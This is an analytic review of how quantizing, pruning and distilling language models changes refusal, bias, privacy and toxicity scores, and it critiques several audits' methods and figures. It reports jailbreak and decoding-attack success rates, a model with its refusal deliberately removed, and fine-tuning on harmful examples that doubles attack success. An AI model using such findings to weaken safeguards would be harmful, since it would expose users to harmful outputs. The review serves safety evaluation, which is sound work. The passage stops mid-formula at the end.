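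Refusals also distorted the fairness results. In one test, the model predicts the incomes of men and women, and a refusal counts as a prediction of low income. The 8-bit GPTQ build refused more than half the questions, so it treated the two groups alike and scored as fairer, though it was useless for the task. The 4-bit build became fairer without refusing more.

Hong and colleagues also repeated their 3-bit and 4-bit experiments with three random samples of calibration data, which few later audits have done. Scores for fairness, ethics and robustness to misleading examples varied by more than 5 points between 4-bit GPTQ builds that differed only in their calibration text. At 3 bits the variation reached 15 points, and MMLU scores did not reveal it. When an audit tests only one build per method, differences of a few points between methods may therefore come from the calibration sample.

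### Seven methods on two models

Von Rad and colleagues added distillation to the comparison. For *UNICOMP* they ran more than 40 datasets on compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT, quantized with GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant, and used published models for the two distillation methods, Minitron and Low-Rank Clone. Minitron's Depth version removes half of Llama's layers, while its Width version makes the layers narrower. Low-Rank Clone, applied to Qwen, learns to project the teacher's weights into a smaller model instead of deleting some of them outright. (A separate audit, *Decomposed Trust* (2025), covers low-rank compression without distillation, in which two thin matrices replace one large one.)

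The value tests came from TrustLLM, a collection of 30 datasets covering six dimensions. The table gives raw retention percentages for three builds of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Score | AWQ, 4-bit | Wanda, 50% pruned | Minitron-Depth, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 99.8 | 83.7 | 92.3 |
| Reasoning | 87.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 |
| Instruction following | 100.0 | 73.0 | 49.4 |
| Safety | 98.0 | 100.7 | 86.4 |
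| Fairness | 67.5 | 85.0 | 69.3 |
| Truthfulness | 90.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 |
| Privacy | 96.1 | 94.7 | 62.0 |
| Ethics | 100.3 | 89.1 | 81.7 |

Reasoning fell further than knowledge in all three compressed models, a pattern that von Rad and colleagues call knowledge bias. The value scores followed no such pattern. The pruned model had the best safety score of the three even though it lost 60 percent of its reasoning performance. The 4-bit model kept nearly all of its performance, except apparently on fairness.

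Some of these figures are very imprecise. The instruction-following test has only 300 prompts, and the 95 percent confidence interval for AWQ's score of 100 runs from 74.5 to 125.5. The intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for the variation between calibration samples that Hong and colleagues measured, so the true uncertainty is greater.

Across 17 builds of the two models, truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated with capability (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90), while safety (−0.04), fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) did not correlate significantly. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that developers can't infer a compressed model's safety from its accuracy and must test it directly. The advice is sensible, but these correlations only weakly support it. With 17 builds, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed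 a moderate relationship. The published scores for safety, fairness and privacy also have serious problems.

### Problems in the averages

Half of the privacy score comes from a test of whether the model leaks private data. The test averages three rates: how often the model refuses to answer, and two measures of how often it discloses the data. Von Rad and colleagues did not reverse the disclosure rates before averaging, so leaking more raises the score. Minitron-Depth refused slightly more often than the original model (65.25 percent against 64.25) and disclosed less on both measures (4.50 against 11.00, and 6.61 against 18.93), but its leakage score fell from 31.39 to 25.45, which counts as a 19 percent loss. With the disclosure rates reversed, the score would have risen by 8 percent.

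The fairness score depends heavily on Adult, a dataset for predicting people's incomes. AWQ's average on the two Adult measures fell from 69.68 to 5.67, which explains almost all of its apparent loss of fairness. Its stereotype score barely changed, and it kept 94 percent of its score for not preferring one social group over another. The paper's table lists lower Adult scores as better, but its fairness formula counts higher scores as better. If the table is right, AWQ's fairness retention was about 168 percent rather than 67.5 percent.

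Jailbreak resistance is the least reliable of the safety score's three parts. Of the 19 jailbreak scores, 13 are identical to two decimal places to a misuse score in the same table, often one for a different build. The misuse test measures how often a model refuses plainly harmful requests, and its prompts differ from the jailbreak test's, so this many matches would be very unlikely by chance. The verdicts of the program that judged the jailbreak replies also matched a human's on only 8 of the 13 replies the researchers checked. These problems cast doubt on the paper's most alarming safety result, in which 4-bit GPTQ cut Llama's jailbreak score from 86.97 to 37.00. The same build refused slightly more misuse requests than the original, 88.67 percent against 86.97.

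The misuse scores are more credible because the judge agreed with the human on all 13 replies checked. Minitron-Depth refused only 35.95 percent of misuse requests, but its average safety score stayed at 86.4 because its jailbreak score was about the same as the original model's and its score on the third part, the test of exaggerated caution, rose from 57.0 to 66.5.

Other ways of averaging can also let a gain on one measure offset a loss on another. Yang and colleagues calculate their trust score as the root mean square of the retention figures for robustness and truthfulness. A compressed model that gains 20 percent on one and loses 20 percent on the other would score 102 percent.

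### Which behavior loses most

Scores on individual tests are more informative than the averages. The next table gives them for the same three builds, with retention in brackets. The retention figures account for guessing on MMLU (four options), BBQ (three) and the clear-cut cases in MoralChoice (two).

| Test | Original | AWQ, 4-bit | Wanda, 50% | Minitron-Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.80 | 73.31 (95%) | 19.48 (25%) | 29.95 (39%) |
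| MMLU | 61.38 | 61.22 (100%) | 40.59 (43%) | 60.87 (99%) |
| BBQ | 79.15 | 76.12 (93%) | 50.47 (37%) | 44.04 (23%) |
| Refusal of misuse | 86.97 | 87.14 (100%) | 77.85 (90%) | 35.95 (41%) |
| Clear moral choices | 98.98 | 98.54 (99%) | 89.37 (80%) | 90.39 (82%) |
| Awareness | 81.10 | 81.59 (101%) | 54.89 (68%) | 72.76 (90%) |

After Wanda pruning, Llama solved only a quarter as many mathematics problems as before and kept 43 percent of its above-chance MMLU score. It still made the accepted choice in 89 percent of clear moral cases and refused 78 percent of misuse requests. On these four tests, values degraded less than capabilities, as we would expect if refusal is a simple, broad disposition. On BBQ, however, the pruned model kept only 37 percent of its above-chance score, less than on MMLU. A researcher who used only BBQ to measure values and only MMLU to measure capabilities would conclude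 that pruning had harmed fairness slightly more than knowledge.

The pruned model's overall ethics retention was 89.1 percent, but the changes within this dimension were just as uneven. Awareness covers the model's grasp of its own abilities and of other people's emotions and perspectives. The pruned model's score for its own abilities fell from 52.50 to 13.17, while its score for emotions fell only from 91.50 to 79.50. On two other tests, which involve judging whether actions are morally acceptable, the pruned model did better than the original, rising from 66.18 to 69.74 and from 62.77 to 66.83.

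The measured loss of knowledge also depends on the test. The MMLU scores for the original and the Wanda build are among those that match Yang and colleagues' results for a different model, so the 43 percent figure may not describe Llama-3.1-8B at all. Von Rad and colleagues also ran a smaller, multilingual version of MMLU. On its English questions, the original scored 69.75 and the Wanda build 58.75, a corrected retention of 75 percent. By that measure, the Wanda build retained knowledge almost as well as clear moral choices, and only its retention of mathematics was much lower.

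Calibration data can also shift the comparison. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on mathematics and science questions instead of web text, the pruned Llama's GSM8K score rose from 36.92 to 55.04. This supports the view that calibration data helps explain pruning's effects, at least on reasoning. They didn't retest refusal on the recalibrated model, so it isn't known whether refusal got worse as reasoning improved.

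The model pruned with Wanda's 2:4 pattern also appears to lose math and knowledge before refusal. It kept 6 percent of the original model's GSM8K score and 7 percent of its above-chance MMLU score, but still refused 59.54 percent of misuse requests, which is 68 percent of the original's rate. However, a harm classifier judged these replies and may have counted gibberish as refusal, so the refusal rate could be too high.

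Minitron-Depth reverses the order, keeping 99 percent of its above-chance MMLU score but only 41 percent of its refusals. Its mathematics score fell about as far as refusal did. Minitron-Width's refusal rate fell to 35.60 percent, almost the same level as Minitron-Depth's, but it kept 67 percent of its original GSM8K score, so refusal declined more than knowledge or mathematics.

The two versions had different parts of the model removed but refused at nearly the same rate, which suggests a common cause, perhaps their shared training. That training may have overwritten the original's refusal behavior, or the students may never have received similar chat training. An audit of the finished models can't distinguish these possibilities. Distillation doesn't always reduce refusals this much. Low-Rank Clone refused 81.18 percent of misuse requests, compared with 90.97 percent for the original Qwen,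 and kept 74 percent of the original's GSM8K score. It used a tenth as much distillation text as Minitron, but it also used a different original model and method, so we can't tell whether the amount of training explains the difference in refusals.

Minitron-Depth's results also suggest that multiple-choice answers are poor evidence of conduct, because a model can pick the right action from a list and still help someone do the wrong one. It chose the acceptable action in 90 percent of clear moral cases, slightly more often than the Wanda build did, but refused less than half as many harmful requests.

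The scores in the AWQ column are almost unchanged, but stable totals can hide changes in individual answers, and von Rad and colleagues don't report how many answers changed. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues on 50 quantized models in which up to 21 percent of responses to bias tests switched between biased and unbiased. Mild quantization can also lower the total score. With SmoothQuant at 8 bits, Llama's BBQ score fell from 79.15 to 56.81. It kept about half of its above-chance score on BBQ, compared with 93 percent on MMLU and 95 percent on GSM8K. This is a single build, and Qwen lost much less, but it shows that a bias score can fall sharply while standard capability scores mostly hold.

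### Compressing a large model or training a small one

Someone who needs a small model can compress a larger one or choose one trained at that size. Hong and colleagues compared uncompressed 7-billion-parameter models with compressed 13-billion-parameter ones and found that neither was consistently better. The 7-billion models scored more than 5 points higher than their larger counterparts on three or four dimensions, always including fairness. The larger models always scored higher on MMLU, ethics and robustness to misleading examples, and their 8-bit versions had the same strengths and weaknesses.

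*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison among much smaller models. It compares a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with four chat models that have about half a billion parameters or fewer. It uses TrustLLM's tests of ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, but not those of refusal or truthfulness.

| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness |
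|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4-bit GPTQ | 78.63 | 40.38 | 67.34 | 69.07 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 65.71 | 27.56 | 62.42 | 48.99 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 51.47 | 48.59 | 60.16 | 47.45 |
| H2O-Danube3-500M | 61.92 | 29.02 | 56.85 | 43.27 |
| MobiLlama-500M | 55.79 | 32.33 | 48.02 | 45.69 |

At 4 bits, the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model take up about 0.75 gigabytes, less than the 1 gigabyte that a half-billion-parameter model needs at 16 bits. Lin and colleagues estimate that the larger model is at most about 1.5 times slower to run. They report that it scores better on every dimension, but SmolLM2 has the better privacy score. The larger model's advantage on the other three dimensions is large because it scored better before quantization, which changed little. These results favor compressing the larger model when memory is fixed, though they come from one model family.

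The quantized model's lead on fairness is the least reliable part of that result. Uncompressed Qwen2.5 models score 48.99 on fairness at 0.5 billion parameters, 71.82 at 1.5 billion, 29.99 at 3 billion and 28.33 at 7 billion. A score that varies this much between sizes may not measure a stable property. Without the fairness scores, the quantized model's average is still about 9 points higher than the best small model's.

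Pruning with Wanda's 2:4 pattern cut Llama-3.1-8B's ethics score from 81.29 to 59.61 and its robustness score from 71.62 to 47.27, but raised its fairness score from 36.03 to 72.04. Because of the fairness gain, the overall average fell only from 59.52 to 55.29. The damaged model may only be answering more randomly, and Lin and colleagues report no capability scores that could help rule this out. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) describes earlier fairness findings as mixed and sometimes contradictory, with the direction of the effect depending on the method and the measure.

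Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model on a set of general instructions, which raised its overall score from 54.85 to 56.45. They didn't train a comparison model on the same instructions without the teacher. The student also scored higher than its teacher on robustness and fairness, so imitation alone can't explain the gain.

GPTQ did better than AWQ in most of Lin and colleagues' tests, the opposite of what Hong and colleagues found at 3 bits. Under GPTQ, the overall score of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 64.93 at 8 bits to 63.86 at 4 and 63.32 at 3, while the 3-billion-parameter model showed no steady decline. The largest loss in Hong's 3-bit GPTQ model was on toxicity, where it began responding to prompts that the original model had mostly declined. Lin and colleagues tested neither toxicity nor refusal, so their models could have a similar failure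 despite stable average scores.

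## Refusal at successively lower precision

Finding the precision at which refusal fails requires testing the same model at several bit-widths on the same harmful requests. Studies that do this mostly find that 8-bit quantization weakens refusal only slightly and that 2-bit quantization often weakens it a lot, but their results at 4 bits conflict.

### Six models from 16 bits to 2

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covers the most precision levels. The study uses six open models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families, with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. The GGUF builds span seven levels: 16 bits, Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M, Q3_K_S and Q2_K, the last of which averages about 2.5 bits per weight. The two largest models have no 16-bit run, so their 8-bit builds serve as the baseline. Five AWQ and six GPTQ builds, all at 4 bits, bring the total to 51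 builds, of which 45 can be compared with a baseline.

Each build answered 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 120 jailbreak prompts, along with questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ. A phrase search counted refusals, and a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the same replies. Every published change in refusal corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 220, so the figures apparently pool the plain requests with the jailbreaks. The quality tests used separate tasks such as summarizing, coding and creative writing, and their main measure was BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how closely a text matches a reference answer.

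Kadadekar called a build a "hidden danger" if its BERTScore fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Someone who checked only quality would approve such a build. Nine builds met the definition, and a tenth (Mistral-7B at Q2_K) missed it because its BERTScore fell by slightly more than 2 points.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
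| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The list includes 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds but only 3 of the 34 GGUF builds, all three at Q3_K_S or Q2_K. At Q5_K_M and above, the refusal rate measured by the judge never changed by more than 2.73 points. The same was true at Q4_K_M, although one Q4_K_M build failed Kadadekar's full set of checks.

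The number of bits alone can't explain the drop in refusals. The 1-billion-parameter Llama refused 93.6 percent of harmful prompts at 16 bits, 90.5 percent at Q4_K_M (4.85 bits per weight) and 80.0 percent at Q3_K_S (3.5 bits), but only 31.8 percent with AWQ, which uses about 4 bits.

Kadadekar also correlated 36 pairs of quality and safety measures across each model's builds. Every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others, which Kadadekar takes as evidence that quality cannot stand in for safety. But six correlations with random signs would include both positive and negative values 97 percent of the time, and all 36 pairs, if independent, would do so about a third of the time. The result is weak evidence that the relationship reverses between models. The ten listed builds are better evidence, if their scores are right.

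### Doubts about the ten failures

The two builds with the largest refusal failures also have the least believable quality scores. Both are 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B, and both gained more than 8 points on BERTScore, although a small model doesn't normally write better text after losing three quarters of its precision. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which describes the same 51 builds and has not been peer reviewed, attributes the gain to the model answering harmful requests at length instead of refusing. But the quality tasks that Kadadekar lists include no harmful requests, so this can't explain the gain. A companion report on quality, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), explains the gain as an artifact of degenerate, repetitive output. If so, these two builds lost quality as well as refusal, and a better quality test would have detected the loss.

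The Phi-2 result is harder to dismiss because its GPTQ build still scored 54.4 percent on MMLU and 71.0 percent on ARC, a science exam, so much of its knowledge had survived. Its loss of refusal is less certain, since the phrase search found refusals on only 3.2 percent of harmful prompts, while the judge found them on 41.9 percent. Banterhearts suggests that AWQ and GPTQ builds often refuse in unusual words, which a fixed list of about 15 patterns misses.

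Whether refusals are counted by phrase search or by a judge can change whether refusal or text quality appears to fail first. By phrase search, Llama-3.2-1B kept 85 percent of its original refusal rate at Q3_K_S and lost 57 points at Q2_K. The loss at Q3_K_S exceeds a 10 percent limit, although BERTScore rose slightly. By the judge's count, refusal changed by no more than 8.2 points in any model at Q3_K_S and 16.4 points at Q2_K, so the Q3_K_S build would not be on the list. It is unclear which method is more accurate at 2 bits, where a judge may misclassify gibberish as refusal.

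Kadadekar checked the Gemma judge by having Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. The two judges agreed on 89.9 percent of them, and the new labels left all ten builds in the same categories. This agreement doesn't resolve the gap between judges and phrase search, which reached 65 points for Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M. Three of the ten builds are versions of Mistral-7B, and their losses of 11 to 16 points were measured with a phrase search that misses most of that model's refusals.

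Sample size is another problem. Banterhearts puts the smallest change its safety tests could reliably detect at 18.3 points, and five of the ten losses are smaller than that. Excluding those five and the two 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B leaves three cases: Phi-2 with GPTQ, and Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ and with GPTQ. The two Llama-3.2-3B builds lost 21 to 23 points of refusal with almost no change in BERTScore. That is enough to support Kadadekar's advice to test refusal directly, whatever the quality scores show.

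The GGUF builds ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Banterhearts acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effect of the quantization format from that of the software. Chat models learn to refuse in conversations that use a chat format, a set of markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. A program that handled these markers differently could therefore weaken refusal without any rounding error. Compression might also weaken the model's response to the markers. Park, Kim and Lee (2026), whom Kaya cites, argue in *Quantization Breaks the Format* that weight compression undermines chat-format safety in models that run on users' own devices.

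Kadadekar also proposes an easy-to-compute warning sign, the Refusal Template Stability Index. It combines four changes in a build's refusals: how many share the most common opening, how many have a unique opening, how varied the openings are, and how long the refusals are. The index flagged all ten listed builds for direct testing and rated 23 of the other 35 as low risk, but its weights and cutoffs came from the same builds. It is also partly circular, because a model that still declines but in new words will score badly on the index and appear to refuse less in a phrase search.

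### Human ratings at 4 and 2 bits

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, relied less on automatic scoring. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B chat models with AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# and AQLM. QUIK leaves the most important groups of weights unrounded. QuIP# and AQLM use vector quantization, which replaces a group of weights with the closest match from a shared list of patterns and can reach 2 bits.

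Their safety test, OpenSafetyMini, contains 1,067 prompts from an older collection, XSafety. To make the test harder, they kept prompts that GPT-4o rated at least 50 out of 100 for the likelihood that a model would decline on ethical grounds, then reviewed them by hand. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model classified each reply as safe or unsafe and agreed with human raters 92 percent of the time. The table measures capability with HotPotQA, a set of questions about supplied documents. The last two columns give the share of the original score that each build kept.

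| Build | Safe replies (%) | Correct answers (%) | Safety kept | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, 16-bit | 93.1 | 68.4 | – | – |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 67.2 | 96% | 98% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 65.5 | 100% | 96% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 66.6 | 91% | 97% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 61.7 | 91% | 90% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 65.3 | 96% | 95% |
| **Mistral-7B**, 16-bit | 84.8 | 71.8 | – | – |
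| AWQ, 4-bit | 83.1 | 70.8 | 98% | 99% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 76.4 | 51.9 | 90% | 72% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 79.5 | 69.8 | 94% | 97% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 70.1 | 68.6 | 83% | 96% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 77.9 | 67.9 | 92% | 95% |

At 4 bits, no method was the safest on both models. QUIK was the safest on Llama but the least safe on Mistral. At 2 bits, AQLM was safer than QuIP# on both models, and the 2-bit AQLM build of Llama was safer than the 4-bit QuIP# build. Safety fell by a larger share than accuracy in six of the ten builds, though often only slightly.

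These ratios probably understate the loss of safety. Kharinaev and colleagues also tested an "abliterated" Llama, modified to remove its tendency to refuse, and 63.3 percent of its replies still counted as safe. If that is roughly the floor for a model that no longer refuses, the Llama builds kept 88 percent of their safety above it with AWQ, 71 percent with 4-bit QuIP#, 70 percent with 2-bit QuIP# and 86 percent with AQLM. Every Llama build except QUIK would then have lost more safety than accuracy. Accuracy may have held up well partly because HotPotQA supplies the documents that contain the answers, so it could fall further on a test of stored knowledge.

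Five linguists also rated the replies of four versions of Llama. They judged 90.6 percent of replies safe for the original model, 90.8 percent for the 4-bit QUIK build, and 78.8 percent for the 2-bit QuIP# build. Between the original and the 2-bit build, unsafe replies rose from 7.4 to 13.5 percent, and gibberish and repetition rose from 0.7 to 6.3 percent. Broken text therefore accounted for almost half of the fall in safe replies.

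The original Llama and the abliterated version, whose refusal behavior had been deliberately removed, both scored 73.9 on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model recognizes unsafe situations. This is further evidence that multiple-choice answers are a poor guide to how a model behaves.

### Attack success from 8 bits to 2

The most dramatic figures for 4-bit models come from *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which measures the damage before introducing a repair method. It reports that AWQ raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.3 percent to 39.1 percent at 8 bits and 42.4 percent at 4 bits. But the AWQ versions were tested under a decoding attack, which tries different sampling settings to draw out harmful answers, and the original model's 0.3 percent was measured without that attack.

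A second table in the same paper gives the original model's scores under the attack. At the setting where the 4-bit model scored 42.4 percent, the original scored 25.1 percent, so quantization accounts for about 17 of those points. Across all six settings, the 4-bit model's increase over the original ranged from 4.5 to 17.3 points for Llama and from 5.7 to 7.5 points for Gemma-7B-Instruct.

The 8-bit builds were nearly as bad, with increases of 3.4 to 15.9 points for Llama and 5.6 to 7.3 for Gemma. Rounding error is an unlikely cause, because the rounding step is about 18 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4. Something else the 8-bit and 4-bit builds shared, such as the software, could have contributed. Hong and colleagues found nothing similar; their 8-bit models lost less than 3 points on every measure.

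Chen and colleagues also followed Llama from 8 bits down to 2 with four methods. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Precision | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 10.5 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 41.7 |
| 4-bit | 17.4 | 18.5 | 16.9 | 42.3 |
| 3-bit | 29.5 | 28.6 | 25.4 | 67.3 |
| 2-bit | 38.6 | 40.1 | 36.9 | 82.0 |

Even at 8 bits, all of these rates are far above the original model's 0.3 percent. But AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA also trained the model further, here on ordinary conversations, and further training can weaken refusal by itself. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes the literature as clear on this. The training data also mattered more than the precision. When Chen and colleagues replaced the ordinary conversations with ten harmful examples, the 4-bit QLoRA model's attack success rate rose from 42.3 to 85.3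 percent.

The changes down each column are better evidence about precision because the method stays the same. Going from 8 to 4 bits added 7 points for AWQ and less than 2 for each of the other methods. Going from 4 to 3 bits added between 8.5 and 25 points, and going from 3 to 2 added another 9 to 15. On this evidence, serious damage starts below 4 bits. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues that also found 2-bit models more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit ones.

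Quality barely changed at 4 bits. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to ordinary questions, the original Llama scored 6.65 and the four 4-bit builds scored between 6.40 and 6.71. Refusal fell before the MT-Bench score did, but for three of the methods we can't tell how much of that fall came from quantization rather than training.

### Quantization and sampling temperature

Chen's decoding attack works because a model's answers depend on how it samples tokens. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it chooses less likely ones more often. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) varied temperature and precision together. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at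 4 bits with AWQ, using six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged the roughly 322,000 replies from the resulting 161 configurations.

Their 4-bit results are much milder than Kadadekar's. Attack success stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before quantization. Its attack success rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. The margin model would explain this if SmolLM3 had been close to complying on many of the prompts it originally refused.

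Quantization can also look harmless when a model rarely refuses harmful requests to begin with. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) tested eight models below 2 billion parameters. Three of them, SmolLM2-135M, SmolLM2-360M and TinyLlama-1.1B, refused few harmful requests even at 16 bits, so their refusal rates could not fall much further.

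Temperature affected the consistency of decisions more than quantization did. In the most vulnerable models Prasad and Pal tested, the rate at which decisions changed reached 53 percent at temperature 1, even where average attack success changed only modestly. The two effects mostly did not reinforce each other. An index of their interaction ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where a positive value means that lower precision and higher temperature together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

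Unquantized models are inconsistent too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with different random seeds. For Llama-3.1-8B, the flip rate between runs was 5.1 percent at temperature 0 and 23.6 percent at temperature 1. In a study that samples one reply per prompt at a high temperature, many random changes of decision could therefore look like effects of quantization. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that safety benchmarks have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0. That range makes small differences between their results hard to interpret.

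### Languages other than English

Almost all of these results come from English prompts. XSafety covers ten languages, but Kharinaev and colleagues seem to have used only one, because their scores correspond to whole numbers of replies out of 2,800, the size of the set in one language. Kadadekar lists the lack of non-English prompts as a limitation.

Limited evidence from other languages suggests that English results understate the problem. In one set of tests, quantization reduced safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. Safety was also more stable under dynamic methods, which set the scale for activations while the model is running, than under static methods, which fix it beforehand. One plausible reason for the language gap is that developers do most of their safety training in English, which would leave refusals in other languages with smaller margins. Testing this would require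 measuring the margins in each language before compression.

### Why the 4-bit results conflict

All the main audits include AWQ at 4 bits, and its measured effect on refusal ranges from no change to a 62-point drop. In von Rad and colleagues' audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused as many misuse requests after AWQ as before. Kharinaev and colleagues found losses of 2 to 4 points, and Prasad and Pal found no loss in seven of nine models. In Kadadekar's study, AWQ lowered refusal in all five models, by 14 to 62 points.

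The scoring method seems to account for part of the difference. Kharinaev and colleagues and Kadadekar both applied AWQ to a version of Mistral-7B. Kharinaev and colleagues used a language model as judge and found that the share of safe replies fell by 1.7 points, while Kadadekar used a phrase search and found that refusal fell by 15.9 points. The prompts and software also differed, so the comparison is not exact, but the phrase search is known to miss most of Mistral's refusals. Even when scored by the judge, the GPTQ build of the smallest Llama lost 44 points of refusal.

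Model size probably also matters. AWQ lowered Llama-3.2's refusal rate by 62 points at 1 billion parameters and by 23 at 3 billion, both measured by phrase search. This fits Shewale and colleagues' finding that larger reward models make fewer close decisions. On general capability tests, models with around 70 billion parameters also stay stable at 4 bits, while smaller ones can do much worse. These tests don't show whether the larger models' refusals are equally stable, and none of the collapses described here involves a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

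Refusal falls before quality in some builds, but the evidence doesn't show that it does so in most. Under Kadadekar's thresholds, it happened in 10 of 45 builds, and only three of those cases are convincing. Banterhearts states that safety degraded faster than quality in most builds. But most builds didn't meet the thresholds, so in those builds either refusal fell only slightly or quality also fell noticeably. Kharinaev and colleagues' Llama results are stronger evidence of an early loss of safety, but they depend on one capability test and a rough estimate of the floor.

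## Refusal and bias as more weights are pruned

Pruning allows finer steps than quantization, since researchers can remove 10 percent of the weights, then 20, and see when each behavior starts to change. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) did this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and of Tülu 2, which is Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used magnitude pruning, SparseGPT, Wanda and GBLM, which adds gradient information to Wanda's scoring rule. They stopped at 60 percent because the models' writing deteriorated drastically beyond that. They measured toxicity and bias but not refusal.

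### From 10 to 60 percent of the weights

The table shows results for Tülu-2-13B as magnitude pruning increases. One classifier scored toxicity in the model's continuations of prompts designed to elicit hate speech. Another scored negative regard, or disrespect, in continuations of prompts that mention particular groups, and the table averages these negative regard scores over 12 categories such as age and religion. The last two columns give perplexity on tweets in African American English and in White-aligned English.

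| Weights removed | Perplexity (Wikipedia) | Toxicity (%) | Negative regard (%) | African American tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.34 | 0.14 | 3.0 | 31.49 | 21.49 |
| 10% | 5.36 | 0.15 | 2.6 | 31.54 | 21.56 |
| 20% | 5.43 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 31.73 | 21.69 |
| 30% | 5.64 | 0.13 | 4.2 | 32.51 | 22.13 |
| 40% | 6.18 | 0.15 | 4.8 | 34.98 | 23.50 |
| 50% | 7.58 | 0.13 | 7.9 | 42.29 | 27.75 |
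| 60% | 13.47 | 0.39 | 17.6 | 73.71 | 43.51 |

Negative regard is the first measure to show a lasting change of at least 10 percent, at 20 percent sparsity. Wikipedia perplexity reaches that threshold at 40 percent sparsity and toxicity at 60 percent. The early rise in negative regard is weak evidence because the score starts so low that a half-point increase crosses the threshold. The effect on truthfulness depends on the pruning method. With Wanda, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 56.8 percent to 49.1 percent at 40 percent sparsity and 29.1 percent at 60 percent sparsity. With magnitude pruning, the share rose to 66.7 percent at 60 percent sparsity, which is hard to believe for such a damaged model.

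Xu and colleagues also tested what they call representational harm, meaning bias in the model's choices between people from different groups. On BBQ questions that supply the fact needed to answer, the 13-billion-parameter models became much less accurate as sparsity rose. They describe the bias score as rising too in one passage and as largely stable in another. They report that pruned models begin to differ clearly from the originals at about 40 percent sparsity. On UnQover, which asks which of two people fits a description when the text gives no clue, bias stayed fairly constant except under magnitude pruning.

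Scores for individual groups changed much more than the overall score, sometimes after only another 10 percent of the weights were pruned. Quantization had the same effect. At 8 bits, Llama-2-13B's BBQ bias rose by 9.4 points on age and fell by 1.2 points on race combined with gender.

Xu and colleagues conclude that compression maintains the existing gap between dialects. This holds for Tülu-2-13B up to 50 percent sparsity, where perplexity on African American tweets stays about 1.5 times as high as on White-aligned ones, but not for Llama-2-7B under magnitude pruning. Removing 40 percent of that model's weights raised perplexity by 45 percent on Wikipedia, 91 percent on White-aligned tweets and 145 percent on African American tweets, as would be expected if compression harms unusual cases first. Pruning with Wanda, however, left the ratio between the two dialects almost unchanged even at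 50 percent sparsity, so the extra harm seems to come from crude pruning rather than from pruning in general.

### Why incoherent text scores as less toxic

Magnitude pruning to 60 percent sparsity lowered the toxicity score of Llama-2-13B, which had no instruction tuning, from 9.38 to 3.31 percent and its negative regard score from 25.1 to 0.4. Xu and colleagues explain that the scores fell because the model's output was no longer language, and the classifiers tend to label broken English as harmless.

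If the classifier never flags gibberish, then

measured toxicity = c · t

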